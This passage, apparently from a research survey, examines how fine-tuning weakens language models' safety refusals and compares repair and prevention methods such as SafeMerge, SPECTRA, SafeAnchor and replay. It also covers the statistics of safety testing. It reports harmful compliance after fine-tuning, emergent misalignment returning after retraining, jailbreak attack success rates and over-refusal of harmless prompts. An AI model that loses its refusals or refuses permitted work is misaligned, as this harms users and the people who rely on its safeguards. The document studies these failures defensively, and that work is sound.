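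The method also worked less well after full fine-tuning, where it removed 57 to 75 per cent of the harmful answers, compared with 88 to 100 per cent in the LoRA experiments above. This is consistent with the evidence that full fine-tuning overwrites more of the earlier model than LoRA does.

### A clinical model repaired in seconds

The quickest repairs change the weights by simple arithmetic. In task arithmetic, the developer makes a copy of the original model and gives the copy extra safety training. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights leaves a safety vector, τ, which records what the extra training changed. The developer then adds a fraction α of this vector to the fine-tuned model:

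τ = θ_safe − θ_original

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + ατ

SafeMerge is more selective. It checks how well each layer's fine-tuned weights agree with the safety vector and blends in the safer weights in the layers where they do not. Neither method requires further training of the fine-tuned model.

Seth and colleagues tried both on a clinical assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations, then measured its refusals on AdvBench and on HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests. They measured its medical accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They also tested RESTA, a variant of task arithmetic, and adjusted the strength of each repair separately.

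| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | MedMCQA accuracy | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 s |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 s |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 s |

Fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate on HarmBench by 29.5 points but barely changed medical accuracy. A team that tested only medical knowledge would not have noticed that the model had begun to answer requests such as how to make illegal drugs.

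SafeMerge gave the best overall result. It recovered about half of the loss on HarmBench (R = 0.49) and nearly three quarters on AdvBench (R = 0.72), and medical accuracy ended slightly above the original level. On the catalyst's scale, which gives present performance as a fraction of the original, refusals on HarmBench fell to 0.66 and then rose to 0.83. That happens to be near the upper end of what burning alone restores to a hydrotreating catalyst.

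The repair times understate the total time needed because they cover only the arithmetic. They leave out the extra safety training that produced the safety vector, the search for the right strength and the tests afterwards. The search is essential, because when Seth and colleagues added the safety vector at full strength, it did far more damage than the fine-tuning had. Refusals fell to 13.5 per cent and medical accuracy to 20.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions.

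Some of the lost refusals may also have been less dangerous than the figures suggest. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, the fine-tuned model repeated a stock sentence about regulations, without refusing or helping. After the repair, it refused clearly.

Task arithmetic had mixed results on other models from the same library. On three whose refusal rates had fallen by 28 to 65 points, R was between 0.68 and 0.84. A fourth, fine-tuned on maths, had lost only 2.8 points, and the repair raised its refusal rate from 77.5 to 96.7 per cent, well above the original 80.3. Training on code had cut another model's refusal rate to 13.6 per cent. The best result for that model came from a method that trains a model away from harmful answers, which raised the rate to 99.1 per cent, also far above the original. These models may have become safer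 than the originals, or they may have become too ready to refuse. As Seth and colleagues point out, we can't tell which from the average refusal rate.

### A repair that missed the main problem

A repair can also restore refusals in general but miss the failure that matters most for the model's job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant for credit decisions on 1,035 loan cases. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. But on prompts designed to draw out unfair lending decisions, the share of answers that gave reasons such as the applicant's sex or religion rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent.

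Repairing the weights raised the general refusal rate to 93.5 per cent, above its original level (R = 1.5), but the share of biased answers fell only to 91.7 per cent (R = 0.14). That small gain is uncertain, because the percentages fit a test of as few as 24 prompts, in which case the gain would be a single answer. Adding a steering vector to the model's activations while it ran reduced the share further, to 83.3 per cent, still well above its original level. The safety vector came from general training in helpfulness and harmlessness, so it may have contained little about fair lending.

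### Restoring the refusal direction

A refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts and helps to produce refusals. A method called SPECTRA copies this direction from the original model into the fine-tuned one without any training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, describe three steps:

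1. Run the original model on harmful and harmless prompts and subtract the average activations for one group from those for the other. Repeat this at different layers and token positions, and keep the direction r that stops refusals when removed and causes them when added.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts and find the few directions in which a chosen layer's output is strongest. The projection onto these directions is Π.
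3. Edit the layer's weights so that its output h becomes

h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r

A harmful prompt should produce a large Πh, so the edit pushes the activations towards refusal. A harmless prompt should produce a small Πh, so the edit should leave the answer almost unchanged.

The researchers tested five published models, fine-tuned from Llama-2 or Gemma-2 for medicine, law or finance. Four had lost hardly any refusals on plain harmful requests. The fifth, a Gemma model for finance, answered 21 per cent of them, and SPECTRA reduced this to zero. On harmful requests about the model's own field, the attack success rate fell for all five, from 71.8 to 7.0 per cent for the Gemma finance model but only from 8.5 to 7.1 per cent for the Llama finance model. Protection against disguised requests also varied. One automated attack still succeeded 43 per cent of the time against the repaired Llama law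 model, down from 66 per cent. The main results compare each repaired model only with its fine-tuned version, so they do not show how close the repair came to the original state.

SPECTRA's clearest advantage is that it caused few new refusals of harmless requests. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, it raised the false refusal rate by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 15.0 points for SafeMerge. This casts some doubt on SafeMerge's good result in the clinical case, where the reported scores did not include false refusals. The comparison is limited because Chhabra and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival, and because ordinary instructions are an easier test than harmless prompts that look harmful.

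They also looked for the source of the loss in the medical version of Llama-2. At the layer they edited, output along the refusal direction had fallen by about a quarter, but changes to that layer's own weights explained almost none of the fall. The layer was receiving a weaker signal from earlier layers. SPECTRA amplifies the remaining signal but does not repair the damage in those earlier layers.

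This edit is more like raising a reactor's temperature, which restores output but not the catalyst's activity, than like burning off coke. If a developer fine-tunes the repaired model again, its earlier layers will already be weakened at the start, and the same edit may then have less signal to amplify.

### Safety adapters for repeated use

Making a separate repair for every fine-tuned model takes work, so Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, propose one that developers can reuse. They start with a safe model and a deliberately weakened copy, then train LoRA corrections in every layer of the copy until it behaves like the safe model again, using ordinary examples to keep it useful. They keep only the corrections in layers that react more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones.

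The result is a safety adapter that a developer can add to any fine-tuned model of the same family. Fitting it to a model takes a few examples and changes only one multiplier per layer, far fewer parameters than an ordinary LoRA correction contains.

Across five models and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by an average of 7.7 points and the adapter lowered it by 11.5, for an R of about 1.5. Accuracy on the new task changed by no more than about 1.2 points in 19 of the 20 cases. Averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 41.0 to 60.0 per cent when the model was fine-tuned to classify news, and the adapter lowered it to 34.0. The rate for Llama-3-8B rose from 36.7 to 43.7 per cent when the model was fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and the adapter reversed only about half of that increase.

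The high values of R should be interpreted with some caution because, by this team's measure, most of the original models already gave harmful answers to around a third of the prompts, which left a lot of room for improvement.

Wang and colleagues present the adapter as an answer to repeated updates, but they did not test it on a model that was updated repeatedly. They applied one adapter to four separate fine-tuned versions of each model, which is like using one regeneration procedure on four different catalyst beds. The experiment therefore does not test Premise 3, which is about regenerating the same bed repeatedly.

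### What a model retains after a loss

Huang and colleagues ran a three-stage experiment to test whether earlier safety training makes a later repair easier. They used versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B that had received no safety training from their developers.

1. They trained each model on safe answers to 8,192 harmful prompts, and varied the number of training steps.
2. They trained it on unsafe answers until its safety score was within half a percentage point of where it had been before stage 1.
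3. They trained it on the safe answers again and measured how fast the score rose.

The models all began stage 3 with nearly the same score, but those with more training in stage 1 relearned faster. The same happened with models trained to write positive or negative film reviews. A model's past training therefore affects how easily a developer can repair it, even when a test of its behaviour shows no trace of that training.

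The trace did show up in the probabilities Gemma gave to the safe answers from stage 1, which the researchers measured at the end of stage 2. In one of three runs, the typical probability per token was about 25 per cent for a model with no training in either stage, 32 per cent for a model given 128 steps of stage 1, and 35 per cent for one given 1,024 steps. Stage 2 used the same prompts as stage 1, so it may account for part of the rise from 25 to 32 per cent. It explains less of the rise from 32 to 35 per cent, because both of those models had been through stage 2.

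Long, thorough safety training may both produce a safer model and make later repairs quicker. By contrast, a long period of activity does not make a catalyst easier to regenerate, and coke that has aged is harder to burn off.

The same memory also preserves bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained models on harmful advice until they showed emergent misalignment, then removed it by training on good advice. A few more steps on the harmful advice brought the misbehaviour back. Two models can therefore have the same attack success rate even though one of them, because of its earlier training, would need much less harmful training to start misbehaving again. Reloading a checkpoint from before the bad training avoids this problem, since the old weights contain no trace of that training.

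The experiment covered one loss and one recovery in fairly small models. It also reversed the safety training by fine-tuning on unsafe answers, so the effect may be weaker or stronger after benign fine-tuning.

### Five rounds of loss and repair

Only one of these studies repeats the whole cycle. Zhang and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B through five rounds, each time training it on harmful answers and then on safety data. The unsafety score after repair tended to rise with each round, so later repairs restored less safety. General ability declined modestly.

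Repair with the set of 950 safety examples remained effective but gradually weakened. With the smaller set, the first repair lowered the unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63. In later rounds, repair had almost no effect, and the score settled at around 0.77 whichever data the model had just been trained on.

A third version used the same 390 questions and answers for damage and repair, with only the preferred answer reversed. This produced the best repairs, but it still didn't return the model to its earlier state, and the score after repair again rose gradually. Training on the reversed preferences doesn't retrace the original path, because each step depends on the gradient of the loss at the model's current weights, and repair starts from different weights than the damage did.

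Each repair restored less safety behaviour, much as a catalyst recovers less activity after each burn-off. Each round of harmful training also did less damage, so the gap between the damaged and repaired scores narrowed from both sides. The catalyst analogy does not explain this second change, because losing metal surface does not make a catalyst more resistant to coke.

The narrowing is hard to reconcile with the relearning experiment. If a model retains the effects of both its safe and unsafe training, each new round should change it faster. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues measured the speed of relearning, while Zhang and colleagues measured the model's final behaviour after a fixed amount of training. A model could relearn quickly at first and still not return to its earlier level. The two teams also used different training methods, and neither tested this explanation.

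Naphtha refiners overcame a similar problem by finding out what burning off coke failed to fix in their catalysts. Nobody has yet identified what builds up in a model over several rounds of damage and repair. Unlike the refiners, a developer can go back to the original checkpoint and fine-tune it on all the data collected since, instead of repairing the same model again. This prevents leftover effects from building up, but the amount of training required grows with every dataset.

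Five rounds of deliberate damage to one model are weak evidence about ordinary maintenance, in which a developer would alternate benign fine-tuning with repair. Seth and colleagues list the stability of repairs under repeated fine-tuning as an open question. The evidence for premise 3 is therefore much stronger for a first repair, which can take little effort and sometimes restores nearly all safety behaviour on ordinary tests, than for a fifth or tenth.

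## Preventing the loss during fine-tuning

Chemical plants also try to prevent deactivation. They trap poisons in guard beds, choose catalysts that resist fouling, and regenerate some catalysts continuously so that little coke builds up. A developer can similarly screen the fine-tuning data, restrict how training changes the weights, or mix in safety examples. If these measures work well enough, the model's safety training will rarely or never need repair.

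### Screening the data

The simplest screen is a toxicity filter, which removes harmful examples from the training data much as a guard bed removes sulphur from a refinery's feed. In both cases the material removed is rarely wanted, since few developers want to train a model on weapons instructions. But harmless examples pass through the filter and can also weaken safety behaviour. They resemble the part of the feed that turns into coke, which a guard bed can't remove.

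A finer screen estimates what each example would do to the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, first train two copies of a model, one to prefer safe answers and one to give unsafe ones. (A different Wang wrote *SafeGene*.) The changes in the two copies' weights define a safety direction and a danger direction. For each candidate example z, the researchers calculate the weight change ΔW that one training step on it would cause. Its risk score is

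risk(z) = Σ (ΔW · V_danger − ΔW · V_safety)

where the sum runs over the parts of the network that LoRA changes, and every vector is scaled to length 1. A high score means that the step points more towards the unsafe copy than towards the safe one.

To test the score, they ranked harmless examples from Dolly and fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-8B on five sets of 1,000, from the riskiest to the least risky. The attack success rates were 71.3, 29.5, 10.2, 7.3 and 2.6 per cent. Scores calculated on this model also ranked the data correctly for the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a developer can do the scoring on a small model. Finding the directions requires harmful data and two extra training runs.

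Bach and colleagues propose a screen that takes less computation and uses only the size of each example's gradient. In their four-task sequence, keeping only the 20 per cent of examples with medium-sized gradients lowered Qwen3-4B's average attack success rate from 16.6 to 6.0 per cent. Keeping a random 20 per cent lowered it to 11.8 per cent, so nearly half of the benefit came from training on less data. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients lowered the rate further, to 3.0 per cent, but reduced performance on the new tasks by 1.8 points.

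The two teams partly disagree about what makes an example risky. When Wang and colleagues did not scale the updates to length 1, so that large updates counted for more, the set ranked riskiest produced an attack success rate of 13.1 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for the middle set. They attribute this to short answers, which got high scores without always doing more damage. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were the most damaging. Gradient size may therefore be a useful screen for some datasets and models but not for others.

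Screening also has a cost that a guard bed does not, since the examples that damage safety may be the ones that teach the new skill. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, treat this as an optimisation problem with a budget for side effects. The ideal weight change Δθ is the one that solves

maximise −g · Δθ, subject to ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

Here g is the slope of the error on the new task, and F is the Fisher information matrix, measured this time on a set of reference prompts. Side effects are limited to ρ, and ε limits the size of the update. When both limits bind, the best update points along −(F + αI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix and α is a positive number chosen so that the side effects equal ρ. This shrinks the update most in the directions that most affect the reference answers. The method then picks the training examples whose combined effect comes closest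 to this update.

In theory, the budget also limits harm. The average probability of a bad answer to the reference prompts can rise by at most √(ρ/2), plus a correction that grows with the size of the update. Without the correction, the limit is about 0.2 percentage points for the ρ of 0.00001 used in a coding experiment, but 71 points for the ρ of 1 used in a medical experiment, which guarantees almost nothing.

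In the medical experiment, this way of choosing the data still reduced side effects. Truthfulness fell by 3.8 points, compared with 6.2 to 8.3 for four other ways. But accuracy on medical exam questions rose by only 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 for the other four. About 77 per cent of the candidate examples taught medicine partly through directions that also affected the reference answers, so protecting those answers limited how much medicine the model learned.

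In the coding experiment, where there was less overlap, careful selection produced a larger gain in coding than replay and changed the reference answers less. Replay mixes stored examples of the old behaviour into the new training data. The main experiments measured stereotyping, truthfulness and general skills, so how well careful selection preserves refusals is unknown. It can protect only behaviour that the reference prompts cover.

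### Blocking changes that affect safety

Some catalysts are hard to foul or poison because of their composition. The nearest equivalent in fine-tuning is to keep training from moving the weights in directions that matter for safety. Guo and colleagues propose a method, SafeAnchor, that does this at every training step.

It first uses 500 safety examples to calculate F for each layer's LoRA weights, and keeps the directions that account for 90 per cent of the sensitivity. There are only about eight of these per layer, in a space that can have 131,072 dimensions. If the columns of V are the safety directions and g is the gradient of the new task's error, the method trains on

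g̃ = g − VVᵀg

Vᵀg measures how much of the gradient g lies along each safety direction (a column of V), and subtracting VVᵀg from g removes that part. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the only safety direction is the second axis, training uses (3, 0). Removing part of the gradient can slow learning, so SafeAnchor puts some of the removed part back in layers that matter less for safety.

An anchor loss also penalises changes in the model's answers to safety prompts. After fine-tuning on each domain, the developer tests the model on 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate is more than 5 per cent below its original level, the developer runs 200 steps of replay on a mixture of safety examples and the current domain's data.

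Guo and colleagues compared this with other methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, after medicine, law and code in turn.

| Method | Safety score | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Correction after each round (Safe LoRA) | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
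| Removing conflicting parts of the gradient (SafeGrad) | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor kept 93 per cent of the original safety score and nearly all of the gain on the new tasks. When the researchers added automatically generated text meant to break refusals, the protected model still refused 78.4 per cent of the requests, compared with 31.2 per cent for the unprotected one.

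Safe LoRA is the method in the table closest to periodic repair. After each round, it projects some of the LoRA correction onto directions taken from the difference between the safety-trained model and an earlier version without that training. SafeAnchor's 24-point lead over Safe LoRA is weak evidence that prevention works better than repair, because Safe LoRA involves no new safety training. Safe LoRA is also sensitive to its settings. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to Mistral after one sequence of tasks, the attack success rate was 77.5 per cent at one threshold and 50.4 per cent at another.

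Resistance is only partial in both models and catalysts. Over five domains, SafeAnchor's safety score fell from 91.4 to 89.8, 87.1, 85.2, 83.4 and 81.6, a loss of about two points per round, while unprotected models lost between 8 and 18. The protected decline is nearly linear, which fits the first and last premises of the case for periodic repair much better than the unprotected runs do. A developer who could tolerate a loss of ten points would have to repair the model after about five rounds. Prevention may therefore make scheduled repair more practical by making an erratic loss slow and regular, although this evidence comes from a single sequence of domains on one model.

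A resistant catalyst gets its resistance when it is made, but the safety directions in a model shift as its weights change. After three rounds, the average cosine between the original and current directions was 0.82. SafeAnchor therefore recalculates the directions after each domain, and without this step the final score was 80.1 instead of 85.2. Protecting more directions may also leave less room for learning, though Guo and colleagues saw no sign of this after five rounds.

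They report no measure of over-refusal, which is a serious gap because a model that had simply become more likely to refuse would also score well on harmful prompts.

### How much the triggered repair contributed

Guo and colleagues added SafeAnchor's parts one at a time. Strict projection brought the safety score to 79.6, and relaxing the projection raised it to 82.4. The anchor loss then raised it to 83.7, and the triggered repair to 85.2. Oddly, relaxing the projection improved safety even though it lets more of the safety-relevant gradient through, and they do not explain why.

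Repair accounted for a small part of the gain in the comparison, 1.5 points, because the test triggered it after only 3 of 15 rounds of fine-tuning. Each repair raised the test score by an average of 2.7 points, so three repairs over five runs added about 1.6 points per run, close to the 1.5 in the comparison.

No run used triggered repair without the other protections, so the experiment does not show that repair is weak. Without projection, repair would probably have started after the first domain, because the unprotected model's score had fallen to 78.3 by then, well below the threshold of about 86.8. Repair might then have recovered more, since more had been lost.

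The three repairs recovered about half of the loss (R = 0.52). In the two runs that needed repair after the code round, 200 steps brought the score to 88.9 and 800 steps only to 89.2, still short of the original 91.4. The longer repair also lowered the score on the new tasks by 1.4 points, compared with 0.3 for the shorter one.

These test scores differ from the safety scores in the table, although both start at 91.4, because the test measures only the refusal part of the composite safety score. After the code round, and after repair where needed, every run scored above 86.8 on the test, yet the average safety score was 85.2.

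Repair took about five minutes when it was needed, while finding the safety directions and projecting the gradients added about half an hour to training on each domain, which would otherwise have taken under two hours. Comparing repair alone with projection alone would therefore be useful, even if projection preserved somewhat more safety.

### Practising refusals or copying the original model

Replay resembles continuous regeneration, since safety training continues throughout fine-tuning. It differs from repair in degree, because a developer who kept shortening the interval between repairs, from every round to every few training steps, would end up with replay.

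Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated two things that a model can learn from replay. They stored 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers, and mixed all 500 into the 5,000 examples for each new task. The error was

E = E_task + b·E_answers + c·E_match

E_answers is the error on the stored answers. E_match is the average squared difference between the raw token scores of the model being trained and those of the original model, on the same stored examples. The model learns to give the stored answers when b = 1 and c = 0, and to match the original model's outputs when b = 0 and c = 1.

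The table gives averages over three task orders. The hard prompts are harmless requests chosen because models often refuse them, and *XSTest* is an easier test of the same kind.

| Model and method | Attack success | Over-refusal, hard prompts | Over-refusal, *XSTest* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
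| Output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| No protection | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Stored answers | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Output matching | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Training on the stored answers made Mistral far safer than it had been at the start, but it then refused two thirds of the hard harmless prompts. The comparison with continuous regeneration fails here, because burning off coke cannot make a catalyst more active than it was when fresh, whereas training on refusals can make a model much more cautious than it was originally. Performance on the new tasks was about the same with every method, so it did not reveal this excess caution.

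Output matching kept both models close to their original behavior, including its faults. E_match is zero when the outputs are the same as the original model's, good or bad, so it does not push training to correct a model that already complies with harmful requests. Mistral therefore still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three quarters of the hard harmless ones. Unprotected fine-tuning had removed most of Llama's over-refusal, so output matching also prevented an improvement.

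Mistral's attack success rate fell slightly below its original level with output matching. This may be because the researchers stored only harmful requests that the original model had refused, so the model was never trained to reproduce its own bad answers.

A developer can adjust the balance between over-refusal and attack success by changing the stored examples. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and both kinds of replay in use, Mistral's over-refusal on the hard prompts fell from 58.8 to 48.0 per cent in one task order and from 64.6 to 50.0 per cent in another. Its attack success rate rose from 8.3 to 13.8 per cent in the first order and from 6.7 to 7.9 per cent in the second. The trade-off was favourable in the second order and less clearly favourable in the first, but both models still refused far more of the hard prompts than the original Mistral did.

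These results are hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' finding that mixing in 10 per cent safety data left the safety score at 64.8. Here, the stored answers made up about 9 per cent of the data, and attack success ended below its original level on both models. The two teams used different safety datasets and measured safety differently. The quality of the examples probably matters at least as much as their share of the data, but nobody has compared the two datasets directly.

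### Protection during a single task

*Unforgotten Safety* reports more favourable results for output matching. The study trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests with helpful answers, and then fine-tuned it on one new task. The attack success rates are averages over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths score | Attack success after code | Code score |
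|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Output matching on stored safety prompts (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Gradient projection when tasks conflict (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Matching the safe model's activations on task data (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Merging the safe and fine-tuned weights (MagMax) | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
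| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

Output matching reduced the attack success rate to 0.5 per cent in this study, compared with 46.7 per cent for Mistral in the other. This may be because output matching can only make a model as safe as the original, and these researchers had just given their original model thorough safety training. The model also lost little coding skill. Its score fell from 20.7 to 18.9 per cent, a difference of three problems on a test of 164.

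The weight penalty did badly on maths, and it was also the weakest protection in Guo and colleagues' table. It adds the error

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

which makes it expensive to move any single weight that matters for safety. This treats each weight separately, but safety seems to depend on directions that combine many weights. That may be why projection, which protects whole directions, works better.

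The paper reports over-refusal only for runs in which the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the task data with harmful examples. After fine-tuning on maths, the model refused 14.4 per cent of harmless prompts with output matching and 1.3 per cent without protection. In these runs, matching activations on the task data gave 3.0 per cent over-refusal and an attack success rate of 2.7 per cent. But when harmful examples made up 20 per cent of the data, its attack success rate rose to 55.6 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for output matching on stored safety prompts. A developer who lets customers upload their own data would have reason to accept some over-refusal in return for output matching's robustness to harmful examples.

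### Why preserving the refusal direction is not enough

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested whether a protective method can be judged by how well it preserves the refusal direction. They measured the cosine between each fine-tuned model's refusal direction and the original one.

Of the Mistral models compared, the safest and the least safe had refusal directions that had moved about equally far from the original. The model trained on stored answers had an attack success rate of 1.0 per cent and a cosine of 0.718 with the original direction, while the unprotected model had an attack success rate of 69.6 per cent and a cosine of 0.737. Output matching kept the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine of 0.976, but attacks still succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time.

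Refusal can also stop depending on the direction. When the researchers removed it from the Llama model trained on stored answers, the refusal rate fell by only 6 per cent of its value, compared with 71 per cent in the model trained to match the original's outputs. The first model may have learned to refuse in another way, or its refusals may depend on a direction in a different layer, since the researchers examined only one layer per model. In either case, a developer might protect or restore the original direction even though the model no longer uses it.

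### A guaranteed region of safe weights

All of these methods reduce the loss on average, but they don't guarantee a reduction on the next dataset. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) aims for a guarantee that holds for any data, including deliberately harmful data. The nearest counterpart in a plant is a fixed operating limit, such as a maximum temperature.

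Their method gives each weight θᵢ an interval from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, and together the intervals form a box around the current model. The researchers look for a large box in which every possible model meets a chosen standard, such as a failure rate below δ. The developer can then fine-tune in any way and move each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. If every round uses the same box, the guarantee does not weaken over repeated rounds, which no other method here can offer.

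The method checks a box by passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. If the input is 2 and a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the output lies between 1.8 and 2.2. After ten such layers, the range is about 0.7 to 5.2. In a real network, the calculated range is usually wider than the true one because the method allows for combinations of extreme values that cannot occur together. This excess grows with the depth and width of the network.

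The guarantee also requires that the starting model already meet the standard, so the method could not certify a failure rate below 10 per cent for a model like Mistral, which begins at 52.1 per cent. The measure of failure must have fixed upper and lower limits, as a percentage does. The test examples must be independent random samples of the requests that the guarantee is meant to cover, so it does not extend to attackers, who choose their prompts to make the model fail.

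Even with suitable samples, the developer needs a margin for chance. If q is the accepted probability of a false guarantee and N the number of test examples, the calculated worst failure rate in the box must not exceed

δ − √(ln(1/q) / 2N)

With 200 examples and q = 0.05, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, so the calculated worst case would have to be no more than 1.3 per cent to guarantee a failure rate below 10 per cent. With 10,000 examples, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points.

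Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the last layer of an image classifier, and single-layer classifiers for hate speech and sentiment that take their input from a frozen language model. None of these generates text, so the experiments are far from a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. In a deep network, the excess in the calculated ranges can make the intervals for the early layers so narrow that those layers effectively cannot learn. At the extreme, the box contains only the current weights, which satisfies the guarantee but makes fine-tuning impossible.

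## Whether a check can show that safeguards have held

Premise 4 is that measurement shows the present state of the model. A chemical plant comes close to this for its output, because it can analyse the product all day and measures the same quantity it sells, such as tonnes of methane an hour. Even then, the product can stay normal while a poison front moves through the catalyst bed. Measuring safety is harder, because a test samples a few hundred prompts from an almost unlimited number.

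### What 240 clean answers establish

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, sends it 240 harmful requests (the number Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used) and gets no harmful answers. If the requests are independent and the model's true failure rate on requests of this kind is p, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)²⁴⁰

If a model gives about 240 answers and all are clean, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of unsafe answers is no higher than about 1.25 per cent, because at that rate the chance of seeing no unsafe answers is only 5 per cent. For n clean answers, the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

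A bound of 1.25 per cent may be too loose for a widely used model. A model that failed at that rate would give 1,250 harmful answers to 100,000 harmful requests of the same kind. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean answers, and 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000.

Small changes are also hard to detect. If fine-tuning doubles a model's attack success rate from 2 to 4 per cent, a comparison using 240 separate prompts for each version has about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The developer needs over 1,100 prompts per version to raise that chance to 80 per cent.

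The calculation also gives too low an upper bound if the prompts resemble each other. Suppose the 240 prompts are 24 requests, each phrased in ten ways, and the model treats all ten phrasings alike. The test then contains only 24 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to about 12 per cent.

The number of attempts matters too, because a model's answers vary at random. A request that draws a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time will probably look safe in a test that sends it once, but someone who sends it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

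Researchers often leave this uncertainty out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also discusses contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions in training. Contamination is a particular danger after re-safeguarding, because if the developer repairs a model with prompts from the test, a good score may show only that the model has learned those prompts.

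Most importantly, the bound covers only prompts of the kind tested. A clean result on plainly worded English requests, however many are tested, gives no bound for disguised requests or for requests in Korean.

### Better images from a less safe model

Research on image generators suggests that damage to safeguards would not show up as worse performance, so a developer who doesn't test safety directly could miss it. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) took versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion that other researchers had altered to stop it producing violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures. They fine-tuned these versions on harmless images and captions, then measured safety, how well the pictures matched the prompts, picture quality, and how well the safety changes had survived.

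They covered eleven methods of making the generator safer. After fine-tuning, picture quality improved for all eleven, and the match between picture and prompt improved or held steady. How well safety survived varied widely between methods. In the table, a positive change in match and a negative change in image error are both improvements, and a higher robustness score means more of the safety survived.

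| Safety method | Change in match to prompt | Change in image error | Robustness of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | +0.030 | −63.7 | 0.149 |
| AdvUnlearn | +0.026 | −57.4 | 0.159 |
| STEREO | +0.026 | −14.8 | 0.383 |
| ESD | +0.016 | −4.9 | 0.684 |
| RECE | 0.000 | −1.4 | 0.980 |

In these five cases, the models whose pictures improved most kept the least safety, so someone who judged the update by its pictures would have preferred those models.

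The robustness scores are useful for ranking the methods but can't be converted into failure rates. The paper defines the score as

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δh))

where Δh is the rise in harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that had not changed would score 0.5. By the same definitions, one method, SalUn, started with a harmfulness of only 0.2, so it could score at most about 0.55 even if fine-tuning removed all of it. The paper gives it 0.726 after full fine-tuning and 1.000 after LoRA. The reported scores therefore don't seem to follow the printed formula, and how far safety fell is unclear. The paper's example images do show models producing unsafe pictures after harmless fine-tuning when they had not done so before.

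*SPQR* also shows how much a result depends on the choice of prompts. The fine-tuned ESD model scored 0.684 for robustness on one set of harmful prompts and 0.607 on a second, but only 0.020 on a third, which contained prompts written to defeat safeguards. A team that tested the model on only one of the first two sets would have judged it far more robust than a team that used the third.

The automated judge also makes errors. Compared with the majority vote of three people who labelled 250 images, it missed 11 per cent of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the safe ones. A judge that missed harmful text at the same rate would raise the upper bound for 240 clean answers only from 1.25 to about 1.4 per cent. False alarms are a bigger problem when the true failure rate is low, because they can outnumber the real failures.

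These results all concern image generation, and a language model may behave differently. But the clinical assistant in the SafeTune experiments also kept nearly all its medical accuracy while it stopped refusing many requests it had refused before.

### Models that differ only after the next update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that two models can answer every possible question identically and still behave very differently after one harmless update. Even a perfect test of a model's answers therefore cannot, by itself, certify that the model will still be safe after its next round of fine-tuning.

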